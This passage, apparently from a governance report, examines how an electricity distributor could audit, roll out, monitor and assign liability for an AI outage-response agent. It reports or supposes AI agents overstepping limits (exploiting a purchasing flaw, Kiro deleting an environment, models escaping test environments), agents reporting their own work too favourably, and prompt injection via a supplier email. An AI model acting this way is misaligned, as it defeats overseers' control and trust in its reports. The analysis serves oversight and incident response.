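The Trustworthy AI Posture proposal by Lupo and colleagues starts from an organisation's duties, whereas Levy and Berger start from what an agent depends on. "Posture" is a cybersecurity term for a continuously updated picture of how well an organisation's protections work. The proposal links each regulation to a claim, the claim to a risk or policy, and the policy to a control. Auditors then receive evidence about the control and report their findings back to management.

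At the distributor, a duty to protect workers might lead to the claim that no crew works more than 12 hours. The control is the filter, and the evidence could be a nightly test that submits a crew that has already worked 13 hours. If the filter accepts that crew, the claim fails, and managers can see which duty is in doubt.

Lupo and colleagues convert results from different tools into pass or fail, then combine them into a status for each claim, system and organisation. If the distributor ran 200 checks a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, and any failure turned the overall status red, that status would be wrongly red on about 18% of days (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), and managers would soon ignore it. A separate status for each claim would be more useful.

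The distributor could use both methods. A readiness check would catch a broken roster feed that no regulation mentions, while the posture method would identify a legal duty that nobody had thought to test.

There is little evidence that either method works in practice. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, and tested it on six scenarios they had written themselves. Its findings matched what they expected in all six. Four scenarios contained an obvious fault, such as a missing document or an agent with no owner. In the other two, the evidence was inconclusive, and the auditor correctly reported this. Levy and Berger did not measure how often it misses real faults or raises false alarms. They also warn that an auditor built on a language model can degrade in the same ways as the agents it checks.

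Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen existing frameworks using their own benchmark and found that the frameworks lacked automation and continuous monitoring. Their proposal reached the benchmark's "posture-ready" level, which is unsurprising because they designed both. They also mapped Australia's AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office product. The mapping is reasonable evidence that people can apply the method, but neither team has compared failures in organisations that use its method with failures in those that don't.

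### Releasing an update in stages

The distributor should treat an agent with a new model as a new agent, and extend its authority in stages:

1. Replay 300 recorded outages with both models and compare the crews they choose. The old model should run twice, because it will sometimes disagree with itself. If its two runs differ in 12 outages and the new model differs from it in 30, the update has probably changed some decisions. Dispatchers can then judge the differing plans without knowing which model wrote them.
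2. Run the new model in shadow mode on live alarms while the old one does the work.
3. Let the new model send crews in one of the distributor's five districts, with no more than three faults open.
4. Extend it to the other districts, then to larger storms.

Large websites can learn a lot from the third stage, because even 1% of their traffic may produce thousands of results within minutes. But the distributor has only about 40 outages a year in each district, or roughly three a month. If the new model made a serious mistake in one outage in 50, the chance of seeing at least one such mistake in a month would be:

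1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%

The distributor would need about 150 outages for a 95% chance, which would take nearly four years in one district. A month's trial would reveal a fault that affects every dispatch, such as an error in the voltage format, but the distributor has to look for rarer mistakes in replays and simulations.

The distributor can do none of this if the developer changes the model without warning. Its contract should fix the model version, require notice of changes and keep the old version available during testing. The same terms should cover the vendor's prompts and tool descriptions, since changing those can also alter the agent's behaviour. If an urgent security fix cannot wait for every stage, the distributor can install it and have dispatchers approve the agent's plans until testing is complete.

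### Rollback and reduced autonomy

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. The distributor should save the model version, prompt, tool descriptions and filter settings as a set, because an old prompt may not work with new tools. Staff should also be able to set aside any notes saved to the agent's memory since the update. Otherwise, if the new model saved a note that the bridge was open, the old model will read it after the rollback.

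A rollback does not undo what the agent has already done, and it may bring back a security flaw that the update fixed. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, rollback is impossible and dispatchers have to take over.

Reducing the agent's autonomy is often faster. Levy and Berger suggest that a failed check on an agent in regular operational use may justify restricting it until it is ready again. The distributor could choose its triggers in advance:

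| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The roster is more than 15 minutes old | A dispatcher confirms each crew |
| The model version is not the approved one | The agent only makes suggestions |
| Dispatchers reversed more than three of the last 20 dispatches | A dispatcher approves each plan |
| The agent got around one of its limits | Staff withdraw its credentials and preserve the records |

Software can apply these restrictions immediately, but a person should lift them, after seeing evidence that the problem is gone. The distributor also has to consider who takes over the agent's work, because in a storm one dispatcher could face dozens of decisions that the agent had been making. The restrictions should therefore cover only the tasks that the fault affects. If the crew roster is out of date, for example, the agent's crew choices need checking, but it can keep reserving parts.

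### What monitoring catches and what it misses

Levy and Berger consider silent failures among the hardest, because the agent keeps producing output as it becomes unreliable. Each signal the distributor might monitor misses some of these failures.

| Signal | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and the age of data | A feed that is down or late | A stuck sensor that keeps sending a normal reading |
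| Refused requests | Attempts to exceed permissions | Bad choices within those permissions |
| Number and total cost of orders | Duplicate orders | A single order for the wrong part |
| Average repair time | A general slowdown | Remote farms that always wait longest |
| Dispatchers' corrections | Mistakes that people recognise | Mistakes that people have come to accept |

Inaction is especially easy to miss. If the agent dismisses a real fault as a faulty sensor, it opens no work order, and its records may look normal. But customers without power will probably phone, so the distributor can compare their calls with its open work orders.

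A monitor that reads the same roster as the agent will also miss any errors in the qualifications listed there. Training certificates, vehicle locations and customers' meters would provide a more independent check.

Slow deterioration is hard to detect when serious mistakes are rare. If they rose from 1% to 2% of outages, the distributor would expect about four a year instead of two. But an unchanged agent would also, by chance, make four or more in about one year in seven. Small corrections are more frequent and may show a trend sooner, though only if they rise along with serious mistakes.

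### The October 2026 incident practices

Once monitoring reveals a problem, the distributor has to decide how to respond. In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published voluntary advice on this in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be unwritten, but the measures must serve to limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it.

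A near-miss is an event that was not a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Both can occur during development, evaluation or use. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movements of physical equipment. A control incident need not affect outsiders or involve hacking.

At the distributor, the definitions might apply like this:

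| Event | Likely category |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a flaw in the purchasing system and uses it to add a supplier | Control incident |
| The agent tries this, and a second safeguard stops it | Near-miss |
| A hidden instruction in a supplier's email makes the agent order parts | Cybersecurity incident, because an attacker directed the agent |
| The agent sends the wrong crew because the roster is stale | Probably none of these, because it stayed within its limits |

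The distributor will probably see the last kind of event most often, so its own procedures need a broader definition. In its announcement, NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That could include some wrong dispatches, but it might leave out an agent that broke through a safeguard without doing damage, which would count under the joint document.

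The ten practices fall into five stages. The right-hand column suggests how the distributor might apply them.

| Stage | Practices | At the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff | Let the agent connect only to listed systems; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Plant test events and see whether the monitors detect them |
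| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Withdraw the agent's credentials and preserve the audit trail |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the forbidden action on a copy of the system and confirm that it now fails |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Call the supplier, meet any legal reporting deadline, and publish the lessons |

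The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes a particular focus on models that are not yet in use or have reduced safeguards. This focus reflects recent events. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments during the summer and hacked real organisations, as did the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

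The joint document says the practices "may also apply to deployers", while the NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses such AI to adopt them. Much of the advice suits the distributor. For example, the agencies tell organisations to assume, when designing their security, that AI agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. They also advise running AI-led test attacks on safeguards only where a stray action could not harm critical systems, so the distributor should run these tests on an isolated copy of its network.

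Other parts of the agencies' advice are less suitable for the outage-response agent. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, but the agent needs its memory and permanent connections to the roster and work orders. They also want organisations to watch for channels through which an agent could copy its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), but the developer holds the weights. A laboratory can leave a failed test switched off for weeks, whereas the distributor needs somebody to send out crews within minutes.

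According to Johnson, the guidance calls for executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. An electricity distributor cannot wait overnight for an executive's approval to stop its agent. It could let the duty manager stop the agent at any time and require an executive's approval to restart it after a serious incident.

Johnson also reports that the agencies warn against relying only on AI to monitor AI. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors in testing because there is so much data to examine. The distributor has only one main agent and its helper, so fixed rules and people could check a much larger share of what the two do.

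It is still unclear how operators, vendors and developers should divide this work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), an announcement of a workshop report, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify. If a model update led the agent to bypass a limit, the distributor might need the developer's records to find out why. The distributor's contract should specify who investigates and how quickly they share their findings.

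### Does the guidance protect third parties?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued on 3 December that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". CPO Magazine identifies him as co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a cloud security company that markets detection and response services and a product called AI Agent Security. Mitiga therefore stands to gain if companies worry about rogue agents.

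The criticism still has some merit, even though the guidance recommends channels for affected third parties to report incidents and its eighth practice is to coordinate with them. A voluntary practice gives victims no right to a warning or to the records, and it depends heavily on the organisation that ran the agent noticing what happened. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer, which suggests that some victims would have to rely on their own monitoring for a first warning.

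The distributor could cause such an incident or suffer one. If its agent disrupted a supplier's ordering system, the supplier would need to know whose agent it was and whom to call, so the distributor could put its name and an emergency number on every order the agent sends. If another company's agent broke into the distributor's network, staff would have to treat it like any other intruder, cutting off its access and preserving the logs before they knew who owned it.

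## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm

Suppose a vendor's update changes how an electricity distributor's outage-response agent reads line numbers, and the distributor skips its usual checks. The next night, the agent sends a crew to the wrong side of a river, and 40 homes stay without power for five extra hours. The backup battery on a customer's ventilator runs out, and the customer goes to hospital. A dairy farm pours away $8,000 of milk.

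Someone who asks who is responsible could be asking any of four things:

- **Who or what caused the harm?** The update, the agent's misreading and the skipped checks all did, if the crew would have gone to the right place without any one of them.
- **Who can explain it?** Perhaps nobody can, if the distributor kept no record of the line number the agent read.
- **Who had a duty to prevent it?** The distributor had duties to its customers, and the vendor had duties under its contract.
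- **Who pays?** It could be the distributor, the vendor or an insurer, or the farm if nobody else has to.

The party that causes harm, the party that owed a duty and the party that pays can all be different. An insurer may pay for harm it had no part in causing, and a model can cause harm but cannot owe a duty or pay. Electricity companies already face this problem with wildfires. Albertoli (2026) argues in *Wildfire Liability Is Becoming a Data Problem, Not Just a Legal One* that a utility's liability no longer depends only on who caused the fire.

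### The claimed accountability gap

Some people worry that agents will cause harm for which nobody is properly responsible. The argument has three premises:

1. No person chose the harmful action.
2. Nobody can establish why the agent chose it.
3. Several firms contributed, and none did enough by itself to deserve the blame.

If responsibility requires someone who chose, understood or controlled the outcome, it seems to follow that nobody is responsible.

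Each premise is partly true. The distributor's managers chose to use an agent, but they did not choose to send that crew across the river. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that the structure of an agentic system can make it hard to tell what caused an action. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) reports that the head of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, wants it to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay.

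The infrastructure operator is answerable when an agent causes harm. The distributor runs the network, employs the crews and decided to use the agent, so its regulator can demand answers from it whatever the model did. When New York's regulator became concerned about AI in September, it audited the utilities' use of it (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

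Courts also do not need to find a person who chose the action before holding someone liable. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, published a non-binding statement on how English law would deal with harm from AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the panel's reasoning that an AI system is not a legal person, so the law must divide responsibility among the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. The panel thinks a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for an agent's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That exception is unlikely to cover a crew going to the wrong place, which is easy to foresee.

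Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They are not automatically liable, and can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was more at fault.

The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because several parties can be liable for the same harm. If three firms' faults each slowed the repair a little, for example, it may be impossible to show that any one fault was necessary or sufficient for the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that under English law it may then be enough to prove that each firm "materially contributed to the damage", provided each had breached a duty of care.

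The agent's opacity is a more serious obstacle. A claimant normally has to prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. That is hard if nobody can establish what the agent would otherwise have done.

### Where a gap remains

English law may also leave a customer worse off when an agent replaces a person. Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability). If a careless dispatcher had sent the crew across the river, the customer could claim from the distributor without showing that its managers had done anything wrong. But the UKJT concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, since it isn't a person.

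The customer would therefore have to show that the distributor itself was careless. That should be possible here, because the distributor skipped its checks. If it had tested the update thoroughly and no reasonable test would have found the fault, the claim might fail, even though the agent had made the same mistake as the dispatcher.

Duties that a party cannot pass to anyone else are an exception. Mishcon de Reya gives the example of an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. If the agent sent an exhausted crew to a live line and a worker was hurt, the distributor would probably be liable even if it had used the agent carefully.

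In the United States, companies further up the supply chain may be harder to hold liable. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the common law of torts, made mostly by judges, will largely govern frontier AI until regulation becomes stronger. An article in the magazine *Noema* argues that under broadly applicable US law, AI developers are liable only if they omitted well-established precautions and the claimant can prove that those precautions would have prevented the injury. Suing the distributor would often be easier for a claimant.

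So someone is answerable, at least in the case of infrastructure operators, but the argument still raises valid concerns about proof and incentives. If the distributor always pays, the vendor has less reason to test its updates, and the distributor's managers may be tempted to blame the dispatcher on shift, who had no practical chance to stop the agent.

### A wrong payment approved by several agents

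ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate the problem with a group of agents that approve payments or update records together and produce a wrong result. If the distributor's finance department used such a group, it might happen like this:

1. A tree-cutting contractor sends an invoice for $480.00. The retrieval agent misses the decimal point and reports $48,000.
2. The planning agent sees that there was a storm last week. It labels the invoice as emergency work, which needs no purchase order.
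3. The execution agent checks that the contractor is an approved supplier and that the planning agent has cleared the invoice. It pays $48,000.

Only the first step contains an obvious mistake, but the manager who exempted emergency work from purchase-order checks also contributed, because a check would have stopped the payment. So did the engineer who let the execution agent pay without looking at the invoice.

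The agencies point out that fragmented logs and opaque reasoning make such a result hard to explain. If the three logs contain only "invoice read", "approved" and "paid", investigators cannot tell whether the wrong amount came from the contractor, the retrieval agent or a later step. The finance department also cannot show that it followed its own payment rules.

For investigations, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method for finding root causes in the whole system instead of a single faulty part. Investigators using it here would ask why the exemption had no upper limit and why nobody had tested the system with a misread invoice. Fixing only the decimal point error would leave the distributor exposed to other wrong amounts.

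### What an audit trail must hold

To reconstruct the payment, investigators would need these records:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The event that started the task, and the authority for it | The invoice arrived, and a finance manager had allowed the agents to pay suppliers |
| The version of each model, prompt, tool and rule | Whether anyone had changed the system shortly before |
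| Everything each agent read, including its memory, in the form it received it | The scanned invoice and the text the software extracted from it |
| Messages between agents | The amount was already wrong when the retrieval agent reported it |
| Each tool request and response | The payment order and the bank's reply |
| Each check, its result and any exemption | The emergency label switched off the purchase-order check |
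| Each human approval, and what the person saw | No person approved this payment |
| The final effect, from a system the agents do not control | $48,000 left the account |

Every log entry should carry the agent's own identity, a task number that all the systems share, and a time from synchronised clocks. Without the shared number, somebody would have to guess which entries in three logs belong to the same task. ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise holding any request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it.

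Complete records are expensive to store and may contain private information, such as a customer's medical needs. The agencies add that agents' logs tend to be long, repetitive and loosely structured, so useful information may be hard to find. The distributor could keep full records of payments and dispatches for years but delete most routine sensor readings sooner. Some laws set minimum requirements for logging.

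Investigators cannot rely on simply rerunning the agents, because the same prompt can lead to a different action. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) adds that behaviour also depends on data, configurations and policies. With the stored inputs, investigators can run the retrieval step many times. If the retrieval agent drops the decimal point in 30 of 100 attempts, they have found a likely weakness. If they then give the other two agents the correct amount and the right payment comes out every time, the misreading was probably a necessary cause. Both tests work only if the developer still offers the same model version.

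Few electricity companies seem ready for such an investigation. An expert told Wilden, for the October article in Utility Dive, that most of them "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not based on a count. Utilities currently use AI mostly for advice, and an agent would leave many more steps to reconstruct.

### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

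A manager could also ask the planning agent why it approved the payment. It might reply that it treated the invoice as urgent because of the storm. The model writes this explanation when asked, using the question and whatever records the software gives it. If the records are incomplete, it may fill the gap with something plausible.

ASD's ACSC and its partners note that training typically rewards language models for text that resembles material people rate highly. Such training is a poor way to get a reliable account of an agent's actions. They also warn that an agent may rely on its internal knowledge without making this clear, so an explanation that cites the storm report may omit what influenced the decision.

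Reasoning that the agent wrote during the run is somewhat better evidence, because nobody was yet looking for someone to blame. But it is still generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the action. Li and colleagues also found that agents often report their own work too favourably.

Investigators can still use an agent's explanation to decide what to test. If the explanation lists the storm as a factor, they can remove the storm from the stored inputs, rerun the agent, and see whether it still approves the payment. The agencies recommend that several independent monitoring systems compare agents' reports with system logs.

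### The AWS outage of December 2025

A dispute about Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, shows that a lot can depend on how the cause of an incident is described. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. According to GeekWire's account of the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

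Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action.

The two accounts agree on more than the dispute suggests. The Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, includes Amazon's explanation that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also cites employees who said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

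| Proposed cause | Would removing it have prevented the outage? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's permissions were too broad | Probably, since Kiro could not have deleted the system without access | Amazon's statements |
| Nobody else had to approve the change | Probably, if the reviewer had noticed the deletion | Employees' accounts, and Amazon's later decision to require peer review |
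| Kiro chose to delete the system | Yes, if a person would have made a smaller change | Anonymous sources; Amazon's public statement does not address the deletion |

Amazon's comparison with other tools shows that the permissions were dangerous whoever used them, but not that the agent's choice was irrelevant. To judge whether it mattered, outsiders would need to know what Kiro read, what it proposed and what an engineer would have done instead. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times mentioned an internal review of the outage, but Amazon has not published one.

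Both sides' evidence has weaknesses. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the access settings, while the sources for the other account are anonymous. The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

Calling the incident "user error" does little to reduce Amazon's responsibility, because the user was an Amazon engineer. But if the distributor bought a similar agent and gave it overly broad permissions, the vendor could call the resulting harm user error and refuse to pay.

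### How contracts divide the loss

According to the UKJT, contracts will usually determine how firms in an AI supply chain share a loss. The distributor has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the developer, but the distributor may have none with the developer. Each contract may limit what the supplier has to pay.

Suppose the distributor pays $500,000 in compensation and other costs after the wrong dispatch. If its contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of $60,000, the distributor bears the other $440,000, even if the vendor's update was the sole cause. The vendor may recover even less from the developer.

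Some companies make their customers bear the whole loss when an AI agent causes harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the US bank JPMorgan does this with its clients. An infrastructure operator may have more bargaining power than a bank's client, particularly before it depends on the product.

A contract between the distributor and the vendor cannot take away the rights of a passer-by who never signed it, so negligence law may apply if the agent harms one. The UKJT thinks careless users and developers of narrow applications are more likely to be liable than the developer of a general-purpose model, especially when the model's use is unforeseeable or poorly tested. However, Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the panel's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more autonomously its system can act. An outage-response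 agent is both a narrow application and highly autonomous, so its vendor would have difficulty avoiding both arguments.

The distributor's own conduct could reduce what it recovers. Mishcon de Reya gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. Similarly, if the vendor had warned the distributor to test the update first, a court might reduce the distributor's damages because it had skipped the tests.

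The contract should therefore cover evidence as well as money. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to specify who is responsible for safety-related updates and to secure access to the information needed to defend a claim. The distributor might accept a lower limit on the vendor's liability in exchange for complete records, because it could not prove its case without them.

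### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof that they were careless, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Reed Smith notes that it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An agent already in use by then would normally stay under the old rules, though lawyers may dispute whether a major later update makes it a new product.

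Individuals can claim compensation under the Directive. The table shows how it would apply to the dispatch error, assuming that the agent was new enough for the Directive to cover it and that a defect in the agent caused the harm.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The ventilator user's injury | Yes |
| Spoiled food in a household freezer | Probably, as damage to private property |
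| The dairy farm's milk | No, because the farm used it only for business |
| The distributor's overtime bill | No, because it is a company's financial loss |

The injured customer could claim from the vendor that sells the agent under its own brand. The farm and the distributor would have to rely on contracts, negligence law or insurance. The Directive could therefore help the people an agent hurts most seriously but do little to spread an infrastructure operator's own losses.

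A court can reduce the problem of opacity by ordering a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) adds that faulty updates and missing security updates can make a manufacturer liable as long as it controls the software.

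Electricity is a product under EU law, and in a 2022 case against the French network operator Enedis, the EU's Court of Justice held that a distributor counts as a producer if it changes the voltage before delivery. That case concerned a power surge and the old product liability rules, so it may not help customers after a simple power cut. But if an agent's mistake led to a surge that destroyed household appliances, customers might be able to claim from the distributor without proving negligence.

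Customers' rights may depend on where they live, because each member state has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December. In August, Reed Smith reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Five days before the deadline, Austria had not yet put a government bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. Recent incidents with agents have revived the debate, as Jahangir (2026) describes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. In October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

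### Exclusions and insurance for agents

The distributor may expect its insurer to cover the $440,000 that the vendor does not pay. With a deductible of $100,000, the insurer would pay $340,000. If the policy excluded losses from AI, the distributor would pay the full $440,000.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Because the exclusions are optional, two distributors with otherwise similar policies may have different cover. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product liability, cyber and technology policies together, since there could be losses that none of them covers.

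An AI exclusion in the distributor's insurance policy can also reverse the position it would want to argue in the AWS dispute. The distributor would want to show the vendor that the agent failed, but show the insurer that an engineer set the wrong permissions. Both would receive the same audit trail, so the distributor should find out how its policy treats a loss with several causes before it needs to claim.

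Some insurers have started to sell cover for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI product performs much worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to certification of agents. These policies may suit predictable errors better than a regional power cut, where losses could exceed the policy's limit. Insurers also have little claims history to base prices on, and one faulty model update could produce claims from many customers at once.

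### The 2024 US framework of roles

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, an attempt to divide these responsibilities before any harm occurred. It made voluntary recommendations to five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. For example, developers were to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, and operators were to monitor how AI performed in their own systems.

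The framework is now mainly of historical interest. The department developed it with an advisory board created under President Biden's executive order on AI. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees. The framework did not specify who would pay for a loss, and it had no separate role for a vendor that builds an agent on another company's model.

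Its basic method is still useful inside a company. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. The distributor could make its head of operations answerable for the decision to use the agent, an engineering manager for updates and permissions, and the duty manager for stopping it during a shift. Each would need the authority and records to do the job. Finance has rules requiring named managers to take responsibility, but elsewhere an operator may have to make these appointments itself.

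## Laws and guidance that apply across sectors

The distributor can choose which manager is accountable for its agent, but the law sets some of the distributor's duties. Few binding rules for infrastructure operators mention AI agents, but general duties apply to an agent because it is an AI system or because it runs on a network the operator must protect. Most of the documents that discuss agents in detail are voluntary.

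In the EU, the main binding laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and NIS2, a 2022 directive on the cybersecurity of essential services. The United States has the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but its detailed rule is not yet final. NIST, the government of Singapore and a group of six cybersecurity agencies offer voluntary guidance.

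| Document | Binding on operators? | Does it mention agents? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Barely; it covers them as AI systems | Duties for high-risk AI start on 2 December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national laws | No | In force |
| CIRCIA | Yes, once the rule is final | No | Final rule under White House review |
| NIST's AI risk framework | No | A planned infrastructure profile does | Version 2.0 in draft |
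| Six-agency guidance | No | Yes | Published in May 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | No | Yes | Published in January 2026 |

### When the AI Act's duties start

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems and were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in critical infrastructure, the new date is 2 December 2027.

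An agent already on the market by then is exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly. The vendor can keep selling the same type of agent to new customers. It is unsettled whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. It probably should, since a new model can alter every decision the agent makes, but that reading would give vendors a reason to keep an old model despite its faults. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, which might matter to a city-owned distributor.

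Companies that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The Digital Omnibus softened this duty, so the distributor has to train its dispatchers but need not guarantee that each of them reaches a particular level of understanding.

### What makes an agent a safety component

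AI used in electricity supply is high-risk if it is a "safety component" of critical infrastructure. Under the definition in the Digital Omnibus, a component can qualify if the vendor intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the second criterion can cover systems that seem at first unrelated to safety.

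The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify AI used in critical infrastructure as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting a dangerous condition or triggering a safe stop. Systems that only inform, organise or optimise do not qualify.

The draft also requires that a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU law on resilience. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one distributor but not at a neighbouring one. The vendor may not know which of its customers are designated, because operators do not have to disclose their designation. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that an operator can instead write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing documents.

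Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also wrote this draft before the new definition took effect. If the court gave full weight to the test of consequences, more agents would be high-risk than the draft suggests.

### The outage-response agent with and without switching

The table assumes that the distributor is a designated critical entity in the EU and that the high-risk duties have started.

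| Version of the agent | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Handles only crews, work orders and parts | Probably not | It organises repairs and does not directly protect the grid |
| Also drafts switching requests, as it does now | Probably not, but arguable | Control-room staff decide on each step and operate the switches |
| Also operates switches | Probably | A mistake could put power on a line that is lying across a road |

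The draft guidelines include an example similar to the agent discussed here. A tool predicts outages and warns the control centre, whose staff can then switch loads to prevent them. The Commission does not consider the tool high-risk, because it does not act by itself and a false warning causes no outage.

Other examples make this less certain. The Commission lists as high-risk a tool that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but lists as not high-risk one that detects such anomalies for a human operator to check. The difference between the two is hard to see, and the outage-response agent, which locates faults and proposes how to reroute power, could be compared to either.

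The case for classing the agent as high-risk would be much clearer if it had permission to operate switches. In the Commission's road traffic examples, software that analyses traffic is high-risk only if it also adjusts the traffic lights. The vendor could reply that the agent's purpose is to restore supply, and that protective relays would still cut the power if something went wrong. Under the draft, companies should take backup systems into account, but relays can miss a live wire on a dry road, which is the situation that makes switching dangerous.

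The Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose and treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a switching agent would remain high-risk even if a person had to approve each step. Splitting the work between two agents would probably not change the classification either, because the draft treats linked components that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system and gives agentic systems as an example.

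The distributor should be especially careful about granting the permission itself. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market. If the vendor sold the agent only for drafting requests and the distributor's engineers connected it to the switches, the distributor might have to produce the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment.

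An agent can also be high-risk even if it does not act on the grid, because the Act's list includes AI that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. This probably covers an agent that ranks crews by how quickly their members usually work, but probably not one that sends the nearest qualified crew.

### What high-risk status would require

If the agent were high-risk, the Act would impose duties on both companies.

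- **Logging.** The agent must record events automatically, and the distributor must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Human oversight.** The distributor must assign trained people with the authority to intervene. The vendor must design the agent so that they can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state.
- **Incident reports.** The distributor must tell the vendor about a serious incident immediately, and also inform the authorities. The vendor must report it within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

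The agent's dispatch to the wrong side of the river would probably be a serious incident, because a customer went to hospital and the definition includes indirect harm. The 15-day limit would apply, since leaving 40 homes without power for five extra hours is not an irreversible disruption.

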